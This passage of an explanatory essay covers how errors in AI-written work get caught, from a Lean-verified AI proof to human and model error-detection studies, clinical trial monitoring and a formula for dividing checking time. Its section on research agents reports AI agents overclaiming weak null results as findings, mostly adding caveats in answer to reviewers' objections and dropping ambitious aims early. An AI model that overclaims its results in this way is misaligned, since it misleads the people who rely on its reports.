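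The proof checker Lean automates most of this work. The author writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof in a precise language, and a small program verifies that every step follows from the axioms and already verified results. A logical gap makes the check fail, and so does an invented theorem, because it has no proof to check. An author can still add an unproved assumption, but Lean can list every assumption that a proof uses.

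In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture with a research system that ran a non-public Anthropic model. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) includes a complete Lean version of the proof. The system found the proof on the third day and improved it twice, and every version passed the check, according to InternetUA's *ШІ за три дні довів математичну гіпотезу* (2026).

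After that, nobody needs to search the argument for a bad step. But somebody still has to make sure that the formal statement means what mathematicians meant. The conjecture concerns a polynomial *p* of degree *d*, which takes *n* bits (zeros or ones) and returns a number between 0 and 1. If the variance of *p* is at least some fixed amount, then at least one bit must have a large influence, meaning that flipping it tends to change the value of *p* noticeably:

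$$\max_i \, \text{Inf}_i(p) \ge \frac{1}{\text{poly}(d)}$$

Here poly(*d*) is a fixed polynomial in the degree. The hard part is finding a bound that doesn't depend on *n*. One can easily prove that some bit has an influence of at least about 1/*n*, but that is a very weak bound when *n* is huge. If the formal statement had accidentally allowed the bound to depend on *n*, Lean would have accepted the easy proof, and the certificate would have looked just as convincing.

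This is the formal equivalent of misreading the problem. A person has to catch it, but can do so by reading the statement and its definitions, which are much shorter than the proof. InternetUA reports that one mathematician rechecked PSI's proof and that a physicist examined its Lean version. Four researchers who had earlier proved a special case were preparing a shorter account of the argument. Their work helps people understand the theorem, which a certificate doesn't do.

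Lean also doesn't check what people write about a theorem, so someone could quote it correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion, for example about which computers to build. The conjecture matters for quantum computing because, as Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had already proved, it rules out very large quantum speedups for yes-or-no questions on most inputs. Aaronson explained that the result doesn't "kill quantum supremacy", despite what readers might have seen on Twitter. Quantum computers can still be far faster on problems with special structure, such as factoring large numbers.

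Expert review of the reasoning also doesn't verify ordinary details such as dates. PSI describes the conjecture as open since 2008, while Aaronson says that the two researchers posed it in 2009. They may have thought of it in one year and published it in the next. The discrepancy doesn't affect the theorem, but a reader who wants the date has to look it up.

The same is true of credit, which is a kind of attribution. PSI built the research system, Anthropic built the model, and other people posed the conjecture and proved special cases. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) says that human researchers still choose the goals, supply the initial strategies and make sense of the results. If that is right, an author list that named only a company or a model would omit their contributions. But Lean can verify a proof without information about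 who contributed what.

Formal checking is most valuable when experts' expectations are wrong. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) discusses OpenAI's proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. The exponent measures how quickly the work of multiplying tables of numbers grows as the tables get larger. For decades, colleagues had told Aaronson they were extremely confident it was 2. A reviewer who judged the proof by whether its conclusion sounded right might well have rejected it.

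### Research by AI agents

No program can check whether a research paper asks a sensible question or whether its experiments answer it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had AI agents investigate the questions from two unpublished papers, then asked the papers' authors to review the results. One paper was about personas and the other about TabPFN, a model for data in tables. Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and each had six days, $3,000 to spend on Anthropic's models, computing power for experiments and web access.

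The agents completed all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers rejected both papers.

| Criterion | Personas paper | TabPFN paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |

The reviewers objected mainly to the core reasoning. They thought the choices of data and experiments were unprincipled and the conclusions didn't follow from the evidence. The agents had proposed ideas much like those of the original authors, then rejected them after testing them on small data sets that were hand-picked or artificially generated. A small test can easily miss a real effect, so a null result is weak evidence that the effect doesn't exist. The agents nevertheless overclaimed by presenting such results as substantive findings.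 They also engaged only shallowly with earlier research, which is closer to an omission.

Rerunning an experiment's code may reveal a bug, but the code for a badly chosen experiment can run perfectly and reproduce every number in the paper. A checker could have found every number in these papers correct and still had no good reason to believe the conclusions.

The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times. The reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. This probably made individual sentences more accurate, so a claim-by-claim audit might have rated the later drafts higher, even though the research design was no better. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with time left and more than half of the $3,000 budget unspent.

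Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. A rejection alone wouldn't mean much, because conference reviewers often disagree. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which about half of the papers accepted by one committee would have been rejected in a second review. But these reviewers had spent months on the same questions, were confident in their scores, and gave specific reasons. One of the two projects also went much the same way when the researchers repeated it with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software.

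### Tasks with and without a clear answer

The results for mathematics and for research look like evidence of what Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and on open-ended ones. All three worked on the study of research agents, which they cite as early evidence that AI can't yet do open-ended research.

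There is good reason to expect such a gap. Liu and colleagues point out that training a model by rewarding correct final answers works well in mathematics, but they argue that in medicine the reasoning has to be sound too. In research it is hard even to say what the correct final answer would be, so developers have less to reward.

But the evidence doesn't show that the gap is growing. That would require measuring open-ended research at least twice, and so far there has been one round of tests, in the summer of 2026, which Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat regularly. Progress in mathematics has been extremely fast. VentureBeat lists a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis among the results of ten days in November. If research agents improved more slowly over the same months, the gap grew, but nobody has shown that they did.

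The comparison is also uneven in two ways. First, a system that looks for proofs can fail a thousand times and succeed once, and Lean will identify the success. News reports then describe the proof and not the failures, so they give little evidence of how often a model's arguments are wrong. The research agents, by contrast, each had to commit to one finished paper. Second, PSI used a non-public model in the autumn, whereas the research agents used public models from the summer or earlier. A newer model might do better at research too.

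Models have become very good at proving conjectures, which takes far more reasoning than looking up a birthday. So even if the gap is real and growing, it doesn't separate details from reasoning. The research agents lacked both a quick, reliable way to find out that they had gone wrong and the judgment to change course when reviewers told them.

### Where reasoning errors are rarer

Errors of detail outnumber reasoning errors in some kinds of output, but the proportions differ widely among the few studies that classify both.

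| Task | Model | Errors of fact or recall | Errors of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing medical records | GPT-4o | 327 | 114 |
| Summarizing medical records | Llama 3 | 271 | 53 |
| Medical exam questions | o1 | 7–14 | 23–30 |

The table omits the four chronology errors, and the ranges for o1 come from reclassifying errors that might be failures of recall. All three models are old, and newer ones should make fewer errors of both kinds. The contrast between the tasks will probably last, because summarizing a record involves copying many facts and drawing few conclusions, whereas an exam question supplies the facts and asks for a conclusion.

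In a proof that has passed Lean, errors of inference are almost certainly rarer than errors in the surrounding text. In open-ended research, the most serious errors seem more likely to be errors of inference, because the agents' engineering worked and their conclusions still failed. Neither comparison is based on a count of both kinds of error in the same documents. A summary also becomes more like research when it has to include a recommendation. A model can copy "the patient's lactate was high" from the notes, but it has to weigh all of the notes to conclude that "the patient can go home."

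## Experiments on what checkers catch

Researchers measure detection probability by planting errors in a text, or choosing one whose errors they have already counted, and asking people to find them. In these experiments, people and language models often miss most of the errors when they read through a text looking for anything wrong. Checkers seem to do much better when they know exactly what to check and have the source.

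### What readers and reviewers notice

In *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report* (2015), Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues asked 260 people, from medical students to professors, to look for discrepancies (pairs of statements that can't both be true) in the tables and figures of a published heart study. The article contained at least 39, none of them planted. In one group of patients, oxygen use fell from 1,546 to 1,539 milliliters a minute, but a table gave the change as −29.3 instead of −7. Another entry was 18.1% of 200 patients, which is impossible because each patient makes up 0.5% of the group.

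The readers missed 95.3% of the discrepancies, and 62% of readers found none. Most readers (82%) missed even the easiest one, a significant difference in heart function between the two groups before treatment. Nobody noticed that the figures implied a patient with a heart failure grade of −24.8, on a scale with no negative grades.

Half of the readers were medical students, and readers reported a median time of 20 minutes, so specialists with more time might do better. But even readers who had published research and spent at least the median time found only 11.5%.

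Many readers also didn't do what the researchers had asked. Only 30% later described searching both main tables for discrepancies. Others had compared the two groups of patients or thought about the conclusions, as people normally do when they read a trial. If every reader had had the same 4.7% chance of spotting each discrepancy, only about 15% of them would have found none. Instead 62% found none and the best reader found 26, so it seems to matter a great deal who is reading and how. (The scoring exaggerates the spread somewhat, because a reader who pointed out several examples of one type in a table got credit for all of that type.)

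Journal reviewers did better with errors of method. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) planted nine major and five minor errors in the methods of each of three papers, then sent the papers to 607 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*. The reviewers found about 30% of the major errors, averaging 2.58 in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. They most often found biased randomization, an unfair way of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper reported this error, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't reject it. Reviewers were especially likely to miss errors about the study's context.

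The reviewers found a much larger share of the serious flaws in method than Cole's readers found of the impossible numbers. The two groups differed in experience and had different tasks, so this doesn't establish that bad reasoning is easier to spot. But it gives some reason to doubt that details are easy to check. Anyone can confirm in five seconds that 1,539 minus 1,546 is −7, but it's hard to think of doing that subtraction when a table has a hundred numbers and none of them looks odd.

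Reviewers also overlook omissions. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomized trials, and *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)* cites evidence that they miss more omissions than they detect. Reviewers may also miss wrong assumptions. Arthur's *Assessment of Errors in Peer Reviews Published With Articles in The BMJ*, a preliminary look at 12 articles, found that reviewers handled errors within a study better than errors in the beliefs behind it.

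General training doesn't help reviewers much. It had only a slight effect on Schroter's reviewers, and Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical research, concluded from ten studies that it may slightly improve error detection. Emails reminding reviewers to use a reporting checklist probably do little or nothing to make published reports more complete. A more structured approach looks better. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, trained junior researchers using an online tool based on such a checklist identified inadequate reporting more accurately than the journals' usual process did.

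People also do better when the material is small and they know what kinds of errors it can contain. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (1999), Raymond Panko had students inspect a spreadsheet with planted errors. Students working alone found 63% of them, and teams of three found 83%. If the members' misses had been unrelated, a team should have found about 95%. People apparently tend to overlook the same errors, so a second reader adds less than one would expect from that calculation.

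### Rare errors and trusted machines

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images of objects. When half of the images contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% did, they missed 30%. This is probably because people who rarely find anything get used to answering "nothing here" and give up sooner.

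If the same thing happens with text, experiments with many planted errors make checkers look better than they would be on a fairly accurate document. Cole's readers missed 95% of the discrepancies even in an article full of them. A more accurate text would still have fewer errors left after checking, although the checker would catch a smaller share of its errors. Out of 1,000 images, people would miss about 35 tools at the higher prevalence and 3 at the lower one.

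A tool that finds errors can also make its user less watchful. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this with a simulated flight task in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Some participants had a computer aid that told them when something needed a response, and it was usually but not always right. When the aid failed to mention an event, these participants responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for participants without an aid. People with the aid also followed its wrong recommendations when their instruments contradicted it.

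An AI checker could do the same to someone reading a report. Suppose a reader working alone finds 50% of the errors, and a tool flags 40%. If the reader searches the rest just as carefully and finds half of what the tool missed, the two together find 70%. If the reader relaxes and finds only a tenth of what the tool missed, together they find 46%, which is less than the reader would find alone.

### A language model as checker

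Iwamoto and colleagues, who sorted the Nikkei newspaper's corrections, also tested whether language models could find the same kinds of errors. They replaced a name, number, date or other word in Nikkei articles with a wrong one, then asked GPT-5.4 to mark the wrong words without using search.

They report the results as precision, recall and F1. Precision is the share of marked words that really were wrong, and recall is the share of wrong words that the model marked, which is the same as detection probability. F1 combines the two:

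$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

GPT-5.4 had a precision of 78.7% and a recall of 38.8%, for an F1 score of 52.0%. Nearly four in five of the words it marked were actual errors, so its warnings deserved attention. The recall is more useful to a checker than the F1 score. GPT-5.4 missed about three in five of the errors, so an article with no marks could easily contain one.

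The researchers sorted the planted errors by the knowledge needed to find them. GPT-5.4 did best when the surrounding text revealed the error, for example when a word had been replaced by its opposite. It did much worse on errors that required outside knowledge, which made up most of the set. This makes sense, because to find those errors the model must have learned the right fact and must also recall it at the right moment.

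Wrong units and misplaced zeros were an exception. GPT-5.4 found these relatively often, even when they called for outside knowledge, because the result is usually absurd. In the researchers' example, a record human body weight is given as 635 grams instead of 635 kilograms, which is obviously wrong even to someone who doesn't know the record. The planted wrong years, by contrast, were all within five years of the right one and looked normal.

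A model without search seems to be worst at finding plausible substitutions, which are the errors that models make most, so it may be poorly suited to proofreading another model's work. Search should help, but the test didn't include it, and newer models may also do better.

On 147 errors that Nikkei had published and later corrected, GPT-5.4's F1 score was only 16.9%. The model found only about 9% of these errors if its precision stayed at 79%, and more if its precision was lower, which is quite possible. Iwamoto and colleagues suggest that real errors depend more on unstated background knowledge. A selection effect probably also contributes, because the newspaper's own editors had already missed every one of the real errors, while no editor had checked the planted ones.

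The GPT-5 checker for AI research papers did better, finding more than half of the planted errors. This fits the same pattern, since a reader can often find a wrong step in a proof from the paper alone.

### People with AI help

A person can look up what a model flags, so the two together might do better than either alone. Semnani and colleagues tested this with eight experienced Wikipedia editors. Each editor spent 30 minutes looking for inconsistencies in one article with CLAIRE, the tool that searches Wikipedia for contradictions, and 30 minutes on a different article without it. CLAIRE highlighted suspicious claims in the browser and linked to the conflicting evidence. Without CLAIRE, editors could use any other tool, including search engines and chatbots.

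The editors found 64.7% more inconsistencies per hour with CLAIRE, and seven of the eight said it made them more confident. It makes sense for CLAIRE to search and for editors to judge, because people are slow to find the page that contradicts a claim but fairly quick to decide whether two passages conflict.

But the researchers had chosen articles known to contain several inconsistencies. Ordinary articles have fewer, and nearly half of CLAIRE's flags in the random sample of Wikipedia statements were false alarms. An editor working on typical articles would therefore spend more time per error found. The researchers also didn't report what share of the known inconsistencies the editors missed, or whether the editors became worse at noticing those that CLAIRE hadn't flagged, as one would expect from the flight experiment. The size of the gain is also very uncertain because only eight people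 took part.

Highlighting works only if it marks the right places. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, gave 30 programmers AI-written code with different kinds of highlighting. Highlighting the pieces of code to which the model had given a low probability was no better than having no highlights. When the highlights marked the pieces that a separate model predicted a programmer would change, programmers finished faster and made more targeted edits. A model's probabilities may be a poor guide to errors because the model can give a low probability to each of several good wordings and a high probability to something false.

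In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with a language model's help. When the model explained its answers, people relied on them more, whether they were right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. A fluent explanation may only make an answer sound better, without giving the reader something to check as a source does.

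AI-written critiques have a similar weakness. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reports that a model OpenAI trained to criticize code caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did. The model also invented bugs, which could lead a person to "fix" correct code. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer imaginary ones, so in this experiment they helped mostly by rejecting false alarms.

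### Comparing every figure with its source

Clinical trials provide unusually direct evidence of what complete checking achieves. Hospital staff copy information from patients' medical records into the trial's forms, and monitors may later compare the forms with the records item by item. This comparison, called source data verification, is very similar to checking every name, date and number in a report against its source.

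Tudur Smith, Stocken and colleagues (2012), in *The Value of Source Data Verification in a Cancer Clinical Trial*, analyzed data from a British trial with 533 patients before and after source data verification. The check found discrepancies in the date of diagnosis for 9.9% of patients, the date of birth for 2.3% and the date of death for 2.4%. Two of the death dates were off by exactly 366 days, apparently because someone wrote the wrong year. The check also found 29 deaths missing from the trial's database.

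None of this changed the main result. The hazard ratio, which compares the rate of death in the two groups, was 1.18 both before and after the check. The errors were spread evenly between the groups and had no consistent direction, so they mostly canceled out. Using dates of death from national records also gave 1.18, and Tudur Smith and colleagues considered this a more efficient check.

The result for tumor shrinkage, which involves more judgment, changed a lot. Before the check, patients on the experimental treatment had 2.45 times the odds of a response. Afterward the figure was 1.67, so more than half of the apparent advantage disappeared, mainly because the two datasets included different scans. The check found 125 scans that were missing from the original data but missed 35 that the original data had included. Where both datasets included the same scan, their classifications of the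 tumor's response differed 13.5% of the time. The problems that mattered most were therefore omissions and differences of interpretation, and hardly any were miscopied numbers.

The monitors also made errors. They missed all four patients identified in the original data as ineligible for the trial.

A more recent trial, I-SPY COVID, tested drugs for severe COVID-19 and used short daily checklists to get the data right the first time. One of its funders then demanded a retrospective check of the data for about 30% of the patients. *Systematic data capture reduces the need for source data verification* (Abbasi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the check changed 1,234 of 340,532 data fields, or 0.36%. It altered the day of recovery in nine cases and added two adverse events, but changed none of the conclusions. The check took 61,073 hours of work and cost $6.1 million, or nearly $5,000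 per changed field.

Some of the people who reported this were leaders of the trial, who had a stake in showing that their checklists worked. The result also depends on those checklists, and a trial with sloppier records might have gained much more. Checking also doesn't always take so much effort. Lane, Davis and colleagues (2013) found in *Evaluation of source data verification in a multicentre cancer trial (PROTECT)* that checking records in a prostate cancer trial took an average of 51 minutes per patient, though they checked only about four forms for each.

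### Targeted against complete checking

*Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring* (Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues, 2017) describes ADAMON, a German study that randomly assigned 213 sites (hospitals or clinics) in 11 clinical trials to extensive or risk-adapted monitoring. Under extensive monitoring, monitors compared all the data for every patient with the source records. Under risk-adapted monitoring, they concentrated on what mattered most for patients' safety and the trial's results. In most of the trials, they checked that every patient existed and had given consent, checked other key data for 20% to 50% of patients, and checked everything for one patient to catch systematic errors. They made more visits to sites that seemed to have problems.

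Independent auditors who didn't know which approach a site had received then looked for remaining major problems. The table gives the percentage of patients with at least one.

| Type of problem | Extensive | Risk-adapted |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 64.2% | 59.2% |
| Consent | 16.2% | 13.8% |
| Choice of patients | 22.0% | 19.1% |
| Treatment | 27.8% | 22.6% |
| Measuring outcomes | 29.7% | 22.7% |
| Reporting serious adverse events | 18.4% | 18.1% |

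Extensive monitoring took 2.7 times as much time on site and left at least as many patients with problems. The raw percentages were slightly worse for extensive monitoring, but the gap almost disappears after adjusting for differences between trials and sites. At best, extensive monitoring could have reduced the share of patients with a major problem by 8.2 percentage points.

The monitors were fairly good at finding errors. In the 1,402 cases where both monitors and auditors examined the consent process, the monitors found problems in 432 and the auditors found problems in another 76. If there were no others, the monitors caught 85% of the cases with problems, compared with 5% for Cole's readers and 30% for Schroter's reviewers. The most common consent problem was a missing, late or wrongly entered date beside the patient's signature, which the monitors could find by checking a short document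 against a definite rule.

Extensive monitoring did seem to help catch unreported serious adverse events, such as deaths or unplanned hospital stays, which staff have to report quickly. Of the events that staff had reported late or not at all, 18% remained unreported under extensive monitoring and 31% under risk-adapted monitoring. This makes sense, because a monitor who reads only some patients' records can't find an event that appears only in the others. The comparison involves just 73 unreported events, but an unreported death could be decisive.

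ADAMON may understate how much complete checking would improve a text. Many of the problems were impossible to correct later, such as a blood test that staff failed to do before a treatment, and others came from trial rules that were too complicated to follow. But a writer who learns of a wrong date can correct it.

Cochrane's *New monitoring strategies for clinical trials* combines ADAMON with another large study. The estimated risk of a major finding was about the same under both approaches (a ratio of 1.03, with an uncertainty range of 0.81 to 1.33), and Cochrane rates the certainty of this evidence as moderate. Most of the other evidence is weaker. In one study, verifying only selected data left an error rate about 1.5 percentage points higher than verifying everything, and made more work for data managers.

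Another study in the review compared sites that received annual visits with sites that relied on central and local checks. Serious problems were found for 6.4% of patients with the visits and 3.8% without them. The visits cost about $2 million extra, and none of the problems missed without them seriously affected patients' safety or the trial's results.

### Whether warning signs find the worse sites

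Targeted checking works best if the checker has some sign of where to look. The TEMPER study, reported in *Triggered or routine site monitoring visits for randomised controlled trials* (Stenning, Cragg and colleagues, 2018), tested this in three British cancer trials. It used warning signs that the trial teams could see from the office, such as missing forms, slow answers to queries and departures from the trial's rules. Monitors visited 42 pairs of similar sites. In each pair, one site had set off these warnings and the other had set off few or none. The table shows how many visits uncovered at least one new serious problem.

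| Problems counted | Sites with warnings | Matched sites |
|---|---|---|
| All major or critical | 88% | 81% |
| Leaving out repeat consent | 86% | 60% |
| Leaving out all consent problems | 69% | 45% |
| Critical only | 36% | 19% |

The warning signs hardly worked on the main measure, where the difference was 7 percentage points and could easily have been due to chance. Much of the reason was repeat consent, where patients have to sign again because the information about a drug has changed. Staff at all kinds of sites were late in getting these signatures, usually after minor changes to the list of side effects. When those findings were excluded, the difference grew to 26 points, with a margin of error from 8 to 44.

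An independent committee had recommended this analysis before anyone looked at the results, and its members didn't know which sites had set off warnings. That makes it less suspicious that the result appears only after researchers leave something out. The monitors did know which sites had set off warnings, though, and might have looked harder at them. A common but trivial error can hide a real difference between good and bad sites, just as nearly every long report will fail if a checker counts every wrong middle initial.

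Even so, the warning signs were too weak to justify ignoring the other sites, since 45% of those had a serious problem unrelated to consent. No single sign was a strong predictor. Slow answers to queries, departures from the rules and a "general concern" among the trial's staff helped somewhat to predict problems, but late forms and a large number of patients had no clear predictive value. General concern may help because it includes things people notice but can't easily put into a formula.

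Work labeled "high risk" doesn't necessarily contain more errors either. *Generating evidence on a risk-based monitoring approach in the academic setting* examined 43 academic studies and found fewer problems in the high-risk ones, perhaps because regulators watched them more closely and their organizers planned them better. Checking high-risk studies more carefully can still make sense, because the label partly reflects how much harm an error could do, and a rare error in a dangerous study may be the most important one to find.

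## How to divide a checking budget

The reasoning that justifies checking dangerous studies more closely also applies to the parts of an AI-written report. For each item,

$$\text{priority} = \frac{\text{chance of error} \times \text{detection probability} \times \text{loss if missed}}{\text{minutes per check}}$$

The numerator is the average loss that one check removes, so the priority is the average loss removed per minute. The checker starts with the highest-priority check and works down the list until time runs out or the remaining checks are worth less than other uses of the time.

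### Estimating the four quantities

The *chance of error* can be estimated from the error rate in an audit of similar output, ideally from the same model on the same kind of task. It should be set higher for details that are exact, obscure or late in a long answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, had GPT-4o write biographies of different lengths. About 5.5% of the facts were unsupported in 100-word biographies and 9.5% in 500-word ones. In one set, 2.9% of the facts in the first sentence were unsupported, against 9.2% in the rest. The model seems to start with its most reliable facts and then run out of reliable ones. GPT-4o is old, so this pattern is more useful than the rates.

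An overall impression of accuracy is a poor substitute for such figures. In the medical answers that *Beyond Majority Vote* examines, the correlation between an answer's overall accuracy rating and the share of its sections with an error was only −0.39. Most answers with three or more sections and the highest possible rating still had an error in at least one section.

No audit gives checkers a ready-made error rate for inferences, so the best they can do is try a low and a high value and see whether the order of priorities changes.

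The *detection probability* depends on the check and who does it. Clinical trial monitors found about 85% of the problems with consent forms, while reviewers for a medical journal found about 30% of the serious flaws in a study's methods. A specialist will find more of the errors in an argument in their own field than someone who can barely follow it.

To estimate the *loss if missed*, the checker can ask what they would do differently if the item were false, and how much harm the wrong action would do. Any unit works if it is the same for every item. The loss is smaller if somebody else will probably catch the error in time, as a pharmacist might catch a wrong dose. It also depends on how people will use the text. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) argues that invented citations do harm because readers take a citation as a sign that evidence for a claim exists. That is a good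 reason to assign a large loss to a reference that part of the argument depends on, but a smaller one is enough for a reference attached to something everyone knows.

The *minutes per check* include finding the source as well as reading it. Timing the first few checks gives a better estimate than guessing.

### A worked example

Suppose a checker has four hours to review a report with 110 peripheral details, 10 decisive details and 8 core inferences. The figures below are assumptions.

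| Kind of item | Number | Chance of error | Detection probability | Loss if missed | Minutes | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive details | 10 | 3% | 95% | 100 | 2 | 1.43 |
| Core inferences | 8 | 5% | 60% | 100 | 30 | 0.10 |
| Peripheral details | 110 | 3% | 95% | 1 | 2 | 0.014 |

If nobody checks anything, the expected loss is 73.3 units, with 30 from decisive details, 40 from inferences and 3.3 from peripheral details. Checking every detail takes 240 minutes, and so does checking every inference. A checker who follows the priorities checks the 10 decisive details in 20 minutes and seven inferences in 210, which leaves 10 minutes for five peripheral details.

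| Plan for 240 minutes | Expected loss removed | Errors caught on average |
|---|---|---|
| Every detail | 31.6 | 3.4 |
| Every inference | 24.0 | 0.2 |
| Highest priority first | 49.6 | 0.6 |

The third plan removes more than 1.5 times as much loss as checking every detail, but it catches less than a fifth as many errors. Of the 3.4 errors that the first plan catches, 3.1 are peripheral. An employer who judged checkers by the number of errors they caught would reward the plan that removes less loss.

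Checking everything would take eight hours and remove 55.6 units. The third plan achieves 89% of that in half the time.

Most of its advantage comes from knowing which details are decisive. A checker who couldn't tell them apart would remove about 0.13 units per minute by checking details at random and 0.10 by checking inferences, so checking every detail would be the better plan. A checker who recognized only three of the ten decisive details would do about equally well with either plan. Sorting the details also takes time, but half an hour of sorting would replace only one inference check, which would have removed 3 units.

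### Where the order changes

Inferences still rank above peripheral details after fairly large changes to any single input. The table shows how much each input would have to change, with the others fixed, for peripheral details to come first.

| Input | In the example | Peripheral details come first |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from a wrong peripheral detail | 1 | Above 7 |
| Error rate of peripheral details | 3% | Above 21% |
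| Error rate of inferences | 5% | Below 0.7% |
| Chance of catching a wrong inference | 60% | Below 9% |
| Minutes to check an inference | 30 | Above 210 |
| Loss from a wrong inference | 100 | Below 14 |

Several moderate changes together can have the same effect. If only 2% of inferences are wrong, each takes an hour to check, and the checker catches 30% of the bad ones, checking peripheral details is narrowly the better use of time. A reader with no training in the subject might catch fewer than 9% of bad inferences, so half an hour spent on each would be mostly wasted. Checking birth years instead would prevent very little loss, so such a reader would do better to find somebody who understands the argument, or to rely on the argument less.

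Checking decisive details comes first unless they are slow to check. If tracing a figure to its original record takes more than 28 minutes, checking an inference comes first.

The rule also treats items as independent, so it undervalues any check that many others depend on. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a report has confused two people with the same name, and that the confusion would do 300 units of harm. The rule gives a two-minute check that catches it 95% of the time a priority of 1.43, the same as a decisive detail.

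### Whether a wrong detail predicts wrong reasoning

If wrong details were a reliable sign of bad reasoning, a checker could use a few two-minute checks to decide whether the half-hour ones were worthwhile. Some readers test nonfiction books this way, looking up a few claims before deciding whether to trust the rest. Nichols and the experts who dismiss a newspaper over a small error would disagree about how informative such a test is.

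A single wrong detail in a long report can't be strong evidence that its reasoning is bad. If 3% of details are wrong, about 97% of reports with 120 details contain at least one error, whatever the quality of their reasoning. The number of errors in a small sample of details is more informative, but only if reports with worse reasoning also tend to have more wrong details.

Suppose, as a generous assumption, that details are wrong 6% of the time in reports with a faulty inference and 3% of the time in the others. In the worked example, the chance that at least one of the eight inferences is wrong is 34%. If a reader looks up 20 details and finds no errors, that chance falls to 21%. One error among the 20 raises it only to 36%, but three raise it to 70%.

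#### Evidence from people

Research on eyewitnesses suggests that the assumption can fail completely. Psychology and Society's *Are People Influenced by Trivial Details?* describes a 1981 study by Wells and Leippe, in which people who correctly identified a culprit remembered peripheral details less accurately. Cutler, Penrod and Martens (1987), in *The Reliability of Eyewitness Identification*, found the same pattern when they showed people a video of a staged robbery, asked about details such as the color of the victim's sweater, and later asked them to pick the robber from a lineup. Memory for the details correlated at −0.21 with correct identification.

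Cutler and colleagues suggest that witnesses who couldn't see the robber's face well paid attention to other things instead. Witnesses who remembered more details were also more likely to pick somebody from the lineup, which may partly explain their errors, since half of the lineups didn't include the robber. Overall, 82% of the participants picked somebody. The correlation accounts for only about 4% of the variation in accuracy, and it comes from people who had a minute or so to take everything in, whereas a writer can go back to the sources.

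Contradictions are a somewhat better sign of error, but still a weak one. In *Beliefs and Data on the Relationship between Consistency and Accuracy* (1999), witnesses to a filmed robbery gave two interviews two weeks apart. No single measure of consistency explained more than 10% of the variation in their overall accuracy, and accuracy on one aspect of the crime didn't predict accuracy on the others. A guide for interviewers from CREST, a British center for research on security threats, warns that only certain types of inconsistency make a memory error more likely.

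Published research gives mixed results on whether small errors go with bigger problems. Wicherts, Bakker and Molenaar (2011), in *Willingness to Share Research Data*, recalculated 1,148 statistically significant results in 49 psychology papers and found 49 inconsistencies. Seven papers contained an error that changed whether a result was significant, and none of their authors had shared their data when other researchers asked. The evidence also tended to be weaker in papers whose authors hadn't shared. Here small errors do seem to go with bigger problems, although refusing to share data isn't itself bad reasoning.

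A larger replication didn't confirm the connection. *Data sharing upon request and statistical consistency errors in psychology* (Claesen, Vanpaemel and colleagues, 2023) examined 286 papers. Errors that changed whether a result was statistically significant appeared in 14 of the 178 papers without shared data (8%) and in 7 of the 108 with it (6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper also cites three earlier studies that found no convincing link.

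Their analysis contains one hint in the other direction, which is that papers with weaker evidence had more inconsistencies even after allowing for the number of results. But this may be partly because errors are harder to detect when an effect is very large, since a mistyped test statistic will usually still agree with "*p* < .001".

Errors sometimes depend more on the subject than on the author. *Nature's Wikipedia and Encyclopedia Britannica Analysis* (Reagle, 2005) compared the error counts that *Nature*'s experts gave Wikipedia and Britannica, and found a correlation of 0.57 across topics. This may be because some topics are harder to write about, or because the same expert reviewed both entries on a topic and some experts are pickier. If the first explanation is right, a checker should expect more errors on difficult subjects, whoever wrote the text. The counts combine all kinds of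 error, so they can't show whether one kind predicts another.

The Swiss newspaper survey slightly supports judging a source by its error rate. Porlezza and colleagues found that newspapers with fewer factual errors also tended to have milder ones, according to the people quoted in the articles. But they compared only five newspapers.

#### Evidence from models

In GPT-4o's biographies, an error in one fact barely predicted an error in the next (the correlation was about 0.1), and there was no clear correlation between facts further apart. In their study of response length, Zhao and colleagues also planted errors in the opening sentence, for example by changing Harrison Ford's birth date, and had the model continue. The facts that followed were about as accurate as they were without the planted errors (91.2% compared with 90.8%).

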